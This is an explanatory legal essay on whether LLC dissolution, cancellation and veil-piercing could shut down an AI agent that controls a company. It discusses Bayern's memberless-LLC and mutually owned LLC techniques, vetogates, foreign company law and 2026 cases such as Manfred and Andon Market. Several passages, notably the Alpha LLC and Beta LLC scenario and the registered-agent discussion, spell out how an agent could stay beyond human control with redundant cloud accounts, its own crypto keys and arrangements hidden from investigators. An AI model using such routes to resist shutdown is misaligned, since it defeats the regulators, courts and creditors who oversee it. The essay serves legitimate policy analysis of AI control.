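# Dissolution and veil-piercing as ways to shut down an AI agent that controls an LLC

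## What LLCs, dissolution and veil-piercing are, and what shutting down an agent could mean

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a US form of business that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name, and its owners do not normally have to pay its debts. Each state has its own LLC statute, and Delaware's is the usual reference point. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

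An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as contracting and paying, without routine human approval. Quinn describes Luna, an AI agent that hires the employees and decides on inventory, prices and daily operations at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Legal scholars have argued since 2014 that software could go further and control an LLC with no human owner or manager. Company law has several tools for ending a company or holding the people behind it liable. Whether any of them would stop such an agent depends on how an LLC works and on what counts as shutting the agent down.

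### The company as a legal person

Lawyers use "person" for anything that can hold legal rights and duties. The law professor Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, lists the capabilities that matter in everyday private law: making contracts, owning property, suing and being sued, employing others and acting on someone else's behalf. An LLC acquires these capabilities through a filing. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, one or more "authorized persons" sign a certificate of formation and file it with the Secretary of State. The certificate must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent (explained below). It doesn't have to name any owner or manager. The LLC is a "separate legal entity" from the moment of filing until its certificate is cancelled.

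An LLC owns its assets and owes its own debts. Under the Delaware Code, a member "has no interest in specific limited liability company property", so the owner of an LLC that holds a delivery van does not own the van. Members and managers also don't have to pay the company's debts merely because they hold those positions, whether the debts come from unpaid contracts or from accidental or deliberate harm.

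Software has none of these capabilities in its own right. The Delaware Code's definition of "person" lists human beings, partnerships, trusts, estates, associations, corporations and governments, but not software. A robot cannot hold title to a house, as Bayern concedes, but it can get the practical equivalent by "inhabiting" an LLC. The LLC holds the title, and the software decides what the LLC does. The legal person is then separate from the decision-maker. A court order against the LLC binds the LLC, but it affects the software only if somebody, or something, carries it out.

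### Members, managers, the operating agreement and the registered agent

The owners of an LLC are called its members. They usually put in money and share the profits, but Delaware requires neither, even of a sole member. A member can also be another company.

Unless they arrange otherwise, the members run the business, and those with more than half of the profit shares have the final say. The Delaware Code lets them appoint a manager, who may be an outsider, to run it instead. By default, each member and each manager can bind the company, meaning that the company must honor a contract any one of them signs. Each can also delegate management powers to someone else, and the delegation is irrevocable if its terms make it so.

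Those arrangements are set out in the operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. Delaware's statute calls it the limited liability company agreement, and it can be written, oral or implied by conduct. The statute's declared policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", and many of its rules open with the words "unless otherwise provided in a limited liability company agreement". The agreement can even leave members with no vote. Much of the law on ending an LLC therefore consists of defaults, and whoever drafts the operating agreement can decide in advance who will be able to end the company.

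A company's registered agent (the term is unrelated to AI agents) is the person or firm it must name in its state of formation to receive legal papers, often a business that does this for many companies. The registered agent forwards the papers and has no say in how the company does business. The role matters because a lawsuit cannot get far until the plaintiff has delivered the papers to the defendant. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC must also give its registered agent the name of a human contact, but this can be an employee or other designated representative who need not own or run the LLC. If nobody can find the registered agent or a manager in Delaware, the plaintiff can deliver the papers to the Secretary of State, who sends them on by letter. So a plaintiff can validly sue an LLC that no human runs, although there may be nobody to open the letter.

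### Why the state of formation sets the rules

An LLC can form in Delaware and do all its business in California. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state where it formed still governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers. The rule exists because a company that trades in thirty states needs a single answer to who its manager is and who may vote to dissolve it. For an LLC formed in another state or country, Delaware likewise uses that place's definitions of "member" and "manager".

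Other laws govern an LLC's dealings with outsiders. If a Delaware LLC defrauds a customer in San Francisco, California's consumer and criminal law can apply to the fraud, while Delaware's LLC statute determines who had authority inside the company and what would dissolve it.

Founders choose where to form a company, so they also choose the rules for ending it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, law professor LoPucki (2018) disputes the usual defense of this freedom, which is that internal rules affect only people who agreed to them. LoPucki argues that entity law also determines who can inhabit a company, what governments and the public can learn about it, and how well governments can police it. The objection is especially strong for an AI-run LLC, meaning an LLC whose decisions an AI agent makes, whoever owns it. The people with the most at stake in whether a company may operate with no human in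 charge may be strangers who never agreed to anything, even though this looks like a question of internal organization.

### Dissolution, winding up and cancellation

Dissolution is the start of a legal process, and the company continues to exist until that process ends.

After dissolution, an LLC exists only to settle its affairs. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves when a date or event specified in its operating agreement occurs, when members with more than two-thirds of the profit shares vote to dissolve it, when it has no members, or when the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, decrees it. Otherwise, the LLC continues indefinitely.

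The next step is winding up, which means collecting the company's assets, paying its creditors and then distributing what is left to its members. The person in charge, by default the existing manager if there is one, can bring and defend lawsuits, sell property and "gradually settle and close" the business, all in the company's name. The company must also set money aside for claims that it does not yet know of but that are likely to surface within ten years of dissolution. The statute sets no deadline for winding up, and until it is complete the members can in many cases revoke the dissolution and continue the business.

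Cancellation ends the LLC's legal existence. After winding up, someone files a certificate of cancellation with the Secretary of State. Certain defaults, such as three years of unpaid tax, lead to cancellation without winding up first. If property or unfinished business turns up after a certificate of cancellation is filed, the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, a person who takes control of the company's property and settles what remains.

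In veil-piercing, a court sets limited liability aside and holds the people or companies behind an LLC liable for its debts. This gives a creditor someone else to collect from, but the LLC continues to exist.

### Four things a shutdown could stop

"Shutting down" an AI-run LLC could mean stopping any of the following.

1. The company's legal existence. It begins with one filing and ends with cancellation.
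2. The company's power to contract and hold property. A court can forbid a company to trade while the company still exists, and dissolution narrows what the company may properly do without taking away its ability to sign and sell.
3. The company's access to its assets. This turns on who holds the passwords, the signing authority at the bank and the keys to any cryptocurrency. A bank can freeze the account of a company whose legal papers are in perfect order.
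4. The running software. An AI agent is a process on some machine. It stops when whoever controls the machine stops it, and if there are copies on other machines, someone must stop those too.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill for companies with AI managers, separately requires an applicant to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent. Dissolving the company would not be enough to terminate the agent.

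Unpaid tax shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose an AI agent runs a small online business through a Delaware LLC formed in late 2026. The agent rents a server abroad, keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys it holds, and never pays the state's annual tax of $400. The first payment is due on June 1, 2027. Once the company misses it, the LLC loses its good standing and can no longer sue in Delaware's courts, but under the Delaware Code its contracts remain valid and it can still defend itself if someone sues. After three months of arrears, the Attorney General may ask the Court of Chancery for an order against further trading. If nobody asks, the next consequence comes on June 1, 2030, when the state cancels the LLC's certificate and its legal existence ends. The agent can still use the wallet after that date, and the server keeps running for as long as the agent pays the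 rent. If an authorized person later files for revival and pays what the company owes, the law will treat the contracts from the intervening period as valid and return the company's remaining property to it.

An agent can also stop running while its LLC continues to exist. If the server's owner had switched off the server in the first week, and no copy of the software existed elsewhere, the agent would have stopped at once. The LLC would still have existed for years, with its debts, its contracts and money that perhaps nobody could reach.

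How useful a legal tool is against an AI-run LLC therefore depends on who can start it, on what grounds, how fast it works, and which of the four things it stops. A tool can do well on some of these and badly on others. Cancellation for unpaid tax needs no lawsuit or proof of harm, but it takes three years, and an agent can avoid it by paying $400 a year. A cloud provider can stop software within minutes, but only on its own machines and only if it has some reason to act.

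### Why the question is live

Delaware's draft bill would create a new type of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), and test it under state supervision. Quinn reported that no one had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of November 19, 2026. James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

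Supporters present legal form as a means of control. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity makes an autonomous system "legible to law" and gives responsibility and damages a defined target. Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They list "the ability to shut a system down" among the benefits. The powers they describe are suspending an AIC, revoking its authorization and asking the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. These powers affect the company's legal status, but someone would still have to stop the software.

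LoPucki reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point, arguing that a legal identity lets an algorithm hide what it is while it trades and accumulates wealth. Because states compete to sell company charters and companies can easily move from one legal system to another, LoPucki considered it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez share part of that premise. They warn that if the activity cannot take place lawfully in the United States, it will move offshore, out of reach of any court.

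The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of companies in mind. An AIC would have to apply to the state, identify its single member and show that it had enough capital, so officials would at least know whom to contact. Delaware requires little more from an ordinary LLC than a name and a registered agent's address. Someone would have to discover that an AI agent controlled such an LLC before anyone could use a legal tool against the agent.

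## How an AI agent can come to control an LLC

An AI agent gains control of an ordinary LLC through the operating agreement, which is private, so the state's records look the same before and after. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first described how this could happen. Bayern observed that before Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, a program had no convenient and legal way to take payment except on behalf of a person or a company. With Bitcoin it could receive funds and pay its own bills, but it still couldn't own a vending machine or make a supply contract. An LLC can do both, and Bayern argued that LLC statutes were already flexible enough for a program to run one with no human in the company.

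Bayern thought the technical challenge would lead some founders to build a working business and then give it up, and that others would do so to offer a service at no more than cost. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparative article by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, adds the case of a digital archive whose founder trusts software more than future trustees to keep it going.

### Bayern's four steps

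Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps.

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any machines that the program runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

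An AI agent can control an LLC through the company's operating agreement. Software has no legal power to bind a company, but an operating agreement does, because it is a contract that courts enforce. Contracts already make the parties' obligations depend on outside facts, as when a lease ties the rent to a price index. The agreement Bayern proposes ties everything the company does to the output of a program, so if the program outputs an order for fifty hard drives, that becomes the company's order. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern calls agreements and algorithms "isomorphic", meaning that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a program that people can observe.

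The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, writing about algorithmic contracts in general, has argued that an agreement that defers to a program may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce far vaguer agreements than the LLC's operating agreement, and that the drafter can make it as precise as necessary.

The program doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern's examples include an escrow service that releases money when a condition is met, and a broker of cloud storage. But the program does need some way to respond to a lawsuit, because a defendant who ignores one loses by default. In 2014 Bayern wrote that artificial intelligence was probably not yet good enough to know what to do when someone sued. The later essay suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company. Agents now recruit staff and deal with vendors,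 so finding a lawyer is no longer much of an obstacle.

Step 3 gives the program's hardware and code a clear owner. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law can assign abandoned property to someone new when nobody can trace it to its original owner. A founder who walked away from a running server might leave its ownership uncertain in this way. If the LLC holds the title, the server has an owner on paper, although no human stands behind the LLC.

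An AI agent in 2026 may own much less than Bayern imagined, because it can rent servers by the hour and run on a model that belongs to an AI company. Step 3 then transfers some contracts and passwords, and the suppliers can still physically cut the agent off.

After step 4, no human inside the company can overrule the program or rewrite the operating agreement. Regulators can still forbid the company to do something, creditors can still sue it, and Bayern accepts that the state might try to dissolve it. Step 4 is the step most open to legal challenge, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that stays without members. A uniform act that several states have adopted sets the limit at 90 days, which Bayern reads as a default that the agreement can change.

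Because of the internal affairs rule, the technique needs only one state to permit it.

### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern offers a variant that avoids leaving a company with no members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, as the only member of each. Both adopt operating agreements that defer to the program. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company has a member throughout, and by the end no human is a member of either.

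Corporate law has long restricted this kind of circular arrangement. If one corporation holds a majority of the voting shares in a second, Delaware's corporation statute bars the second from voting any shares it holds in the first, because the first corporation's directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no such bar in the typical LLC statute, which legislators did not write with takeovers of public companies in mind.

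A ban on voting would make little difference. Neither company has to vote for the arrangement to run, because each operating agreement already gives the decisions to the program. The ban would also stop B from changing A, which is what the founder wants.

The two companies can also be formed in different states. Bayern mentions that this would complicate any investigation of them, because the documents, and perhaps the courts with jurisdiction over each company, would be in different places.

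### Members who stay but have no power

In the simplest arrangement, a human is the LLC's sole member in name and the agent runs the company. A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits, so the agent depends on that person's continued cooperation. The founder can give up the power to amend in advance. Under the uniform act, an operating agreement may require that an outsider consent to any amendment or that some condition be met first, and the drafter can choose a condition that will almost never be met. The company then has a human member to name on a form, but that member can't change how it runs.

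Several members can restrict one another in the same way. Bayern imagines four people who support the project, require unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the program, and sign private contracts not to interfere or seek dissolution. The most extreme example is a company with 1,000 members, mostly strangers in different places whom the founder pays a token sum to join. Any new business decision or amendment needs 990 of them to take part and agree. The founder also pays twenty members to vote against everything, although eleven would be enough to block any proposal.

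Bayern calls these obstacles "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a bill. Lawyers already write milder versions into ordinary operating agreements, such as a rule that major decisions need a supermajority. Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but Bayern says they rarely do, and that a careful drafter would try to prevent members from asking for dissolution.

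A founder might lie by naming a member who doesn't exist or, if a dispute began, by replacing the operating agreement with a more conventional one until the case ended. Bayern argues that an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it, and that operating agreements are not public.

Control can also shift to an AI agent without special drafting. Bayern and colleagues describe human decision-makers who consult a system more and more often, cite its advice as their reason for acting, and eventually defer to it out of habit. These people keep all their formal powers and can still stop the agent, provided they notice a reason to and remember how. This is a much weaker kind of autonomy than the four-step technique gives an agent, but it is the easiest kind to create by accident.

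### Would a court accept the result?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has been the main critic of Bayern's reading. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argued that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern wrote his 2019 essay largely as a reply.

Scherer and Bayern disagree partly about how statutes define an LLC. New York's statute defines it as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concluded that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute provides for LLCs that have temporarily lost all their members. That section allows them 180 days, or any other period that the operating agreement sets. Virginia law and the uniform act both let a founder create an LLC that initially has no members. The uniform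 act's drafters wanted to allow "shelf" companies, which are formed now for later use.

Bayern has the better argument on the wording. A statute that provides for memberless LLCs can't also make them impossible by definition. But these provisions cover gaps before the first member joins or after the last one leaves. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from a company that software runs indefinitely, and a judge focused on the provisions' purpose could give that difference more weight than Bayern does.

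A second objection concerns who may manage a company. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, requires both the representative and the one represented to be persons. Scherer reads the uniform act as allowing only members and managers to run an LLC, and takes the words "him or her" in New York's provision on managers as a sign that legislators expected humans to have ultimate control.

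Bayern replies that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, regardless of the pronoun the drafters used. The uniform act doesn't support Scherer's argument either, because it applies the term "member-managed" to every LLC that is not manager-managed. An LLC with no manager is therefore member-managed, even if it has no members who could manage it.

Bayern's technique also avoids the problem of personhood because it doesn't appoint the software to any position. The program's output fills in the terms of a contract, and the company, which is a legal person, does the buying and selling. Lawyers already treat an online shop's ordering system this way, so the shop owes the goods when the program accepts an order. An agreement that named the software as "manager" would be easier to challenge.

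Bayern suspects that Scherer really objects because the result seems too strange for a court to tolerate, and answers with a hypothetical. A robot causes its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company. They sue, arguing that the company should have dissolved when its founder left. Bayern asks what a court could usefully do. Returning the house would give the seller, who has already been paid, a windfall, and the neighbors have suffered no legal wrong that entitles them to sue. If the company had sold cloud storage instead, a court might have to undo millions of completed transactions.

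The story is persuasive about past transactions but less so about future ones, because a court could dissolve the company and leave the purchase alone. Bayern's own account of dissolution as the start of a winding-up period supports this. The neighbors' lack of a claim is the more serious difficulty, because no judge will consider whether the arrangement is absurd if nobody with a right to sue objects.

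Bayern also points out that courts and scholars once doubted that a company could have a single owner, and single-owner companies are now routine. This shows that company law can accept new arrangements, though a one-person company still has a human whom a judge can question.

Even if Scherer is right about memberless LLCs, the argument doesn't apply to two LLCs that own each other or to a company whose members have signed away their power, so those routes would remain open. Bayern quotes an earlier post in which Scherer saw nothing that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup", and takes this as agreement that the technique would work in practice, whatever courts might say about it in theory.

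### German, Swiss and British companies

In 2017, Bayern and colleagues, including specialists in German, Swiss and UK law, asked whether the same arrangement would work in those countries. They found some room for it in each country as the law then stood, but most of the legal forms they examined require a human being in a governing role, which American LLC statutes do not.

A German GmbH, the model for limited liability companies elsewhere, needs at least one person to form it. It can later be left without an owner, for instance if its sole owner dies and it inherits its own shares. German scholars call the result a *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or no-man company, and have argued about it since 1915. Some consider it impossible, others think it could last forever, and the prevailing view is that it can exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main arguments against letting it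 last is that it has nobody to make its decisions, and Bayern and colleagues observe that software could make them. However, only a human can be a GmbH's director, and they did not know whether that rule would survive a constitutional challenge.

Swiss law is stricter. A Swiss corporation cannot own all of its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, which rules out the kind of circular ownership that Bayern proposes for LLCs. Every Swiss company also needs a governing body made up of humans. Its members may let software make the management decisions, but they might then be personally liable as if they had made those decisions themselves. An owner could agree to cover a passive director's losses, which might persuade someone to take the job.

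The best Swiss candidate is the foundation, which has no members. The authorities require a board of at least three humans, and a government body supervises the foundation permanently. The foundation's purpose must also benefit someone. Running a free public archive would probably qualify, but a foundation that existed only to keep its own software running might fail for lack of a beneficiary.

In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible because the two members it needs can both be companies, and they could agree to treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. If those members were UK companies, each would still need a human director.

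Bayern and colleagues also consider an LLP whose two members withdraw at the same moment. No rule would automatically end the LLP. A member who lets an LLP operate for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but once both have left, there is no member to hold liable. They still expect such an LLP to be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and because only members can sign off its accounts, it would fall behind on its filings until the registrar struck it off.

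Requiring a human director gives a court someone to summon and hold responsible, although software can still make the decisions, as in the Swiss case. A founder who doesn't want such a director can form an LLC in the United States instead.

### Manfred and Andon Market

The two best-known AI-run businesses of 2026 are less radical than Bayern's design, as far as anyone has documented them.

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. JBizNews reported that ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), the agent applied online for a federal tax number and received it within seconds. It also opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a wallet that can hold more than 30 kinds of cryptocurrency.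 According to Claw Times, Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, told CoinDesk that the company knew of no AI agent that had previously formed its own company from start to finish. Conder also runs Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio.

Filling in the forms for a company doesn't make an agent its owner, any more than it would a paralegal. The important facts are who the members are, what the operating agreement lets them do, and whether a human has guaranteed the company's debts. JBizNews names no owner, member or guarantor. According to BlockEden.xyz, the bank required the usual customer-identification information, so the account should be traceable to someone. Manfred is evidence that an agent can complete the paperwork, but the legal ownership of Aineko LLC will remain unclear until the operating agreement becomes public.

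The claim that the agent acted on its own initiative also comes from the business that sells the infrastructure. A later ClawBank demonstration, in which two agents made a contract over a logo, gives some idea of how much the agents decide for themselves. Conder told Unchained that the agents had received a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, so they chose the deal after a human had decided that they should make one.

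Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages, is much better documented. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner", but the legal arrangements are conventional. Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, signed the three-year lease and then handed the space to Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the market's owners gave the agent $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) found that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

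Luna has real day-to-day authority over the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the agent dealing with vendors and customers itself. KTVU reported muddled staff schedules and large orders for things the shop didn't need, which suggests that nobody was checking each decision.

Humans have made the final decision on at least one serious matter. In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, then humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although headlines announced that an AI had fired a person.

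Luna also depends on a supplier. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the agent's tablet in the shop labeled "Claude Fable 5.2", a model from the AI company Anthropic. Andon Labs could presumably end Luna's management by switching the agent off, and the company would still be the tenant and the employer.

Commercial services for agents copy this pattern. The financial firm Meow offers to set up an LLC for an AI agent in about fifteen minutes. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes an arrangement in which the human operator's own company owns 100 percent of the agent's LLC, and Meow verifies the identity of the person who ultimately owns it. Closing the business is meant to be easy, with the LLC dissolved, the bank account closed and the company card deactivated, but this relies on an owner who is still there and wants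 to close it.

### Alpha LLC and Beta LLC

We can test each legal tool against the same invented case. A founder forms two companies in Delaware, Alpha LLC and Beta LLC. Both operating agreements give effect to the decisions of the same AI agent, which runs both businesses. Each company admits the other as a member. The founder then withdraws from both companies and keeps no passwords, no veto and no right to return.

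Between them, the companies have the following resources:

- $300,000 in a US bank account, which the founder opened before leaving and the agent operates online;
- $1.2 million in cryptocurrency, in a wallet whose keys the agent holds;
- accounts with two cloud providers, either of which can run the agent if the other cuts it off;
- a registered agent in Delaware, which charges an annual fee.

The agent pays the companies' bills and taxes on time, so the bank and the cloud providers have no reason yet to look closely at either company. The agent has broken no law that anyone knows of, and the founder doesn't answer letters. Alpha and Beta are each other's only member, and if a human asked the members to vote for dissolution, the agent would cast both votes.

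## Dissolution without a court: no members, unpaid fees and expiry clauses

An LLC can dissolve, or lose its legal existence, without a court case or proof that it did harm. This can happen when its last member leaves, when it stops paying fees or filing reports, or when it reaches an expiry date set in its operating agreement. But most of these triggers apply only to a company that neglects something, and an AI agent is well suited to tracking deadlines.

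### When the last member leaves

The rule on memberless companies often matters after a death. Farrell Fritz's *Trouble Down on the Farm*, a law firm's account of an Iowa dispute, describes a father who owned every unit of an LLC. The operating agreement did not make his children members when he died. Iowa's statute allows 90 consecutive days for a new member to join.

Several states use the same 90-day period because their legislatures borrowed from a common model. The *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for states to adopt, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the states' wording differs in ways that matter to a founder who wants to leave a program in charge.

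Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution*, in the version in force until it was amended on October 1, 2026, let transferees prevent dissolution. A transferee has a right to the company's payouts but no vote. The company continued if the transferees entitled to most of the payouts agreed to admit a particular person and someone joined under that agreement. The uniform act gained a similar exception in 2013. Under that act, a member who withdraws keeps the right to payouts as a transferee. The founder in Bayern's four-step procedure could therefore bring in a new member during the 90 days, unless the founder had given away the right to payouts.

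Minnesota Statutes' *Events Causing Dissolution* counts the 90 days without members only "following the admission of the initial member or members", so this provision never dissolves a company that has not yet had a member. This exception helps little if a founder wants a program to run the company, because an operating agreement is an agreement among members, so a company that has never had any has no agreement to follow. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes, a company without members dissolves on the 91st day unless someone has joined by then, or sooner if a statement of dissolution takes effect first.

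Delaware starts from the opposite end. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", but a new member can prevent this by joining in time. There are two ways to do it:

- The last member's personal representative, typically an executor, agrees to continue the company and to become a member or nominate one.
- Someone joins under a clause in the operating agreement written specifically for a company that has run out of members.

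Either way, the new member's membership takes effect from the moment the last member left, so the company is treated as always having had a member. The deadline is 90 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

A living founder who resigns normally has no executor, so Bayern's technique would depend on the second route. The new member can be another company, so an agent that can form an LLC online can create the missing member itself, provided the founder included the right clause.

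### Can an operating agreement waive the limit?

Bayern's technique leaves the company without members permanently, so the 90 days that the uniform act allows are not enough. Bayern treats that limit as a default that the operating agreement can change, and Fagan gives the textual argument. The act lists the terms that an operating agreement may not vary. The list includes the grounds on which a court can dissolve a company, such as illegality, fraud and oppression of a member, but not the 90-day limit. Fagan applies a standard rule of interpretation, that a legislature which lists some items means to exclude the others, and concludes that the limit is not mandatory.

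The drafters' commentary supports this reading. In a comment on how long an LLC lasts, NCCUSL calls the 90-day provision "a default rule". Another comment puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an operating agreement violates the list. Farrell Fritz also describes Iowa's provisions as defaults that the father's agreement had failed to alter.

An opponent could begin with the other items on the list. In the 2013 text that Fagan uses, the item that protects court-ordered dissolution doesn't mention administrative dissolution by the state either, yet a drafter can't waive administrative dissolution because a different item protects the state's filing rules. Another item forbids an operating agreement to restrict rights that the act gives to people other than members and managers. Those rights include some that arise when a memberless company dissolves. The last member's legal representative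 may wind it up, and if the representative fails to, transferees may appoint somebody or ask a court to step in. None of them can use these rights if the company never dissolves. Fagan could reply that the rights arise only after dissolution, so a clause that prevents dissolution doesn't restrict them.

The better objection is that an operating agreement can govern only what the act lets it govern, which is relations among the members, their relations with the company, the rights of managers, the company's activities, and how to amend the agreement. The list of forbidden terms only limits that power. Members can use the power to give an heir 180 days instead of 90. It is much less clear that they can use it to settle what happens when the company will never have members again, because there would be no relations among members to govern and nobody left who could change the agreement. A judge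 could accept that the 90 days are a default and still hold that a company must eventually have a member.

This objection also has a weakness, because under the uniform act the company itself is bound by the operating agreement and can enforce it, so the contract still has one party after the last member leaves. On the wording alone, Bayern and Fagan have the stronger case, and the drafters' comment is hard to explain away. But a court reluctant to let an ownerless company run forever would have reasonable grounds to refuse. Fagan is also cautious about the conclusion, writing that the lawfulness of such a company after 90 days "remains uncertain".

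The argument would depend on different wording in Delaware, where the sentence that dissolves a memberless company lacks the usual opening words "unless otherwise provided". A drafter can't delete the rule, but can lengthen the period for finding a new member, and the section sets no maximum. If an agreement allowed 500 years, a court might enforce it, given the statute's policy of freedom of contract, or might decide that a clause nobody expects to use doesn't really provide for a new member. Until somebody joined or the 500 years ran out, nobody could be certain whether the company had dissolved.

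Two LLCs that own each other avoid the dispute, because the 90-day period starts only when a company has no members, and each of them always has one. Shortening the period to 30 days, or making it impossible to waive, would not affect them.

### Unpaid fees, missing reports and missing registered agents

In administrative dissolution, the state office that keeps the company register dissolves an LLC for failing a routine duty. The procedure exists mainly to clear abandoned companies off the register. The 2006 text from NCCUSL sets out the steps:

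1. The company is more than 60 days late with a fee, a tax, a penalty or its annual report.
2. The Secretary of State records the failure and sends the company a copy.
3. The company has 60 days to put things right or show that there was no failure.
4. If it does neither, the Secretary of State files a declaration of dissolution.

The company therefore dissolves, at the earliest, about four months after it misses a payment, and it has two years from then to apply for reinstatement. The 2013 revision suggests a longer first period of six months and also allows dissolution when a company has had no registered agent for 60 consecutive days. Under the revision, reinstatement takes effect from the date of dissolution, as if the company had never stopped trading, but outsiders who relied on the dissolution are protected.

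The annual report could cause trouble for a company without members, because the 2013 revision requires the report to name at least one member, or one manager if managers run the company. A memberless company with no manager can't truthfully do this, though a cross-owned company can name the other company that owns it.

Delaware cancels an LLC's certificate of formation, without first dissolving the company, if the LLC fails to pay its tax or lacks a registered agent. Cancellation takes three years for unpaid tax but can take a month for lack of a registered agent. A registered agent may resign by filing a certificate with the state, and if the company doesn't name a replacement within 30 days, Delaware cancels its certificate of formation under the state's LLC statute. The statute also lets a registered agent resign because the company has failed to supply an up-to-date human contact.

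A private firm can therefore start a process that ends a company's legal existence in 30 days, with no lawsuit and no proof of harm. This is the fastest trigger that needs no court, and it depends on someone who already has a reason to write to the company. An AI agent could easily defeat it by hiring another of the many firms that act as registered agents the same day and naming a paid representative as its human contact. Even after cancellation, the company can apply for revival, as it can after unpaid tax. The threat would become serious only if registered agents had to check who was behind each client and all refused the same clients.

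### Wyoming's rule for inactive DAOs

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO register as an LLC. Dilendorf and Tabba (2021), in *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC*, explain that such a company may be "algorithmically managed", which makes the statute unusually explicit about software control.

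As enacted in 2021, the law dissolves a DAO that has neither approved a proposal nor taken any action for a year. This suits a project that its members have abandoned, and it would also help clear away a company whose AI agent has stopped running and left money behind. A company whose agent is still trading would never meet the condition, since the agent takes actions every day.

The 2021 text also lets the Secretary of State dissolve a DAO by order if it no longer serves a lawful purpose. This power is potentially stronger because the Secretary can use it against an active company without waiting for a missed payment. The Secretary would still have to learn what the company was doing, and a company with one illegal product and several legal ones could argue that its purpose remained lawful.

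Other parts of the law make the software easier to find and alter. According to Dilendorf and Tabba, the company's public articles must identify any smart contract that directly manages it, and an algorithmically managed DAO may form only if its smart contracts can be updated. As they describe it, the rule does not require a human to hold the power to update them, so the AI agent might hold it. The articles may also restrict dissolution. All of these provisions apply only to companies that declare themselves DAOs, so a founder who dislikes them can form an ordinary LLC, in Wyoming or elsewhere.

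### Expiry clauses

A founder who wanted a safeguard against an AI agent could write into the operating agreement that the company dissolves each January 1 unless a named human has signed a renewal in the previous month. The company would dissolve if the human did nothing, so nobody would have to notice misconduct. Of the triggers that need no court, this one could do the most to keep a human in control, but the founder has to choose to include it.

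A clause that dissolves an LLC on a stated event needs exact wording. JD Supra describes a dispute over an operating agreement that dissolved the company on the "resignation or removal" of all its managers if nobody replaced them. A manager had died, and the court refused to treat the death as either. A clause that dissolves a company when "the AI agent ceases to operate" could raise similar arguments if the company replaced the agent with a newer model, or if one copy of the agent stopped and another did not.

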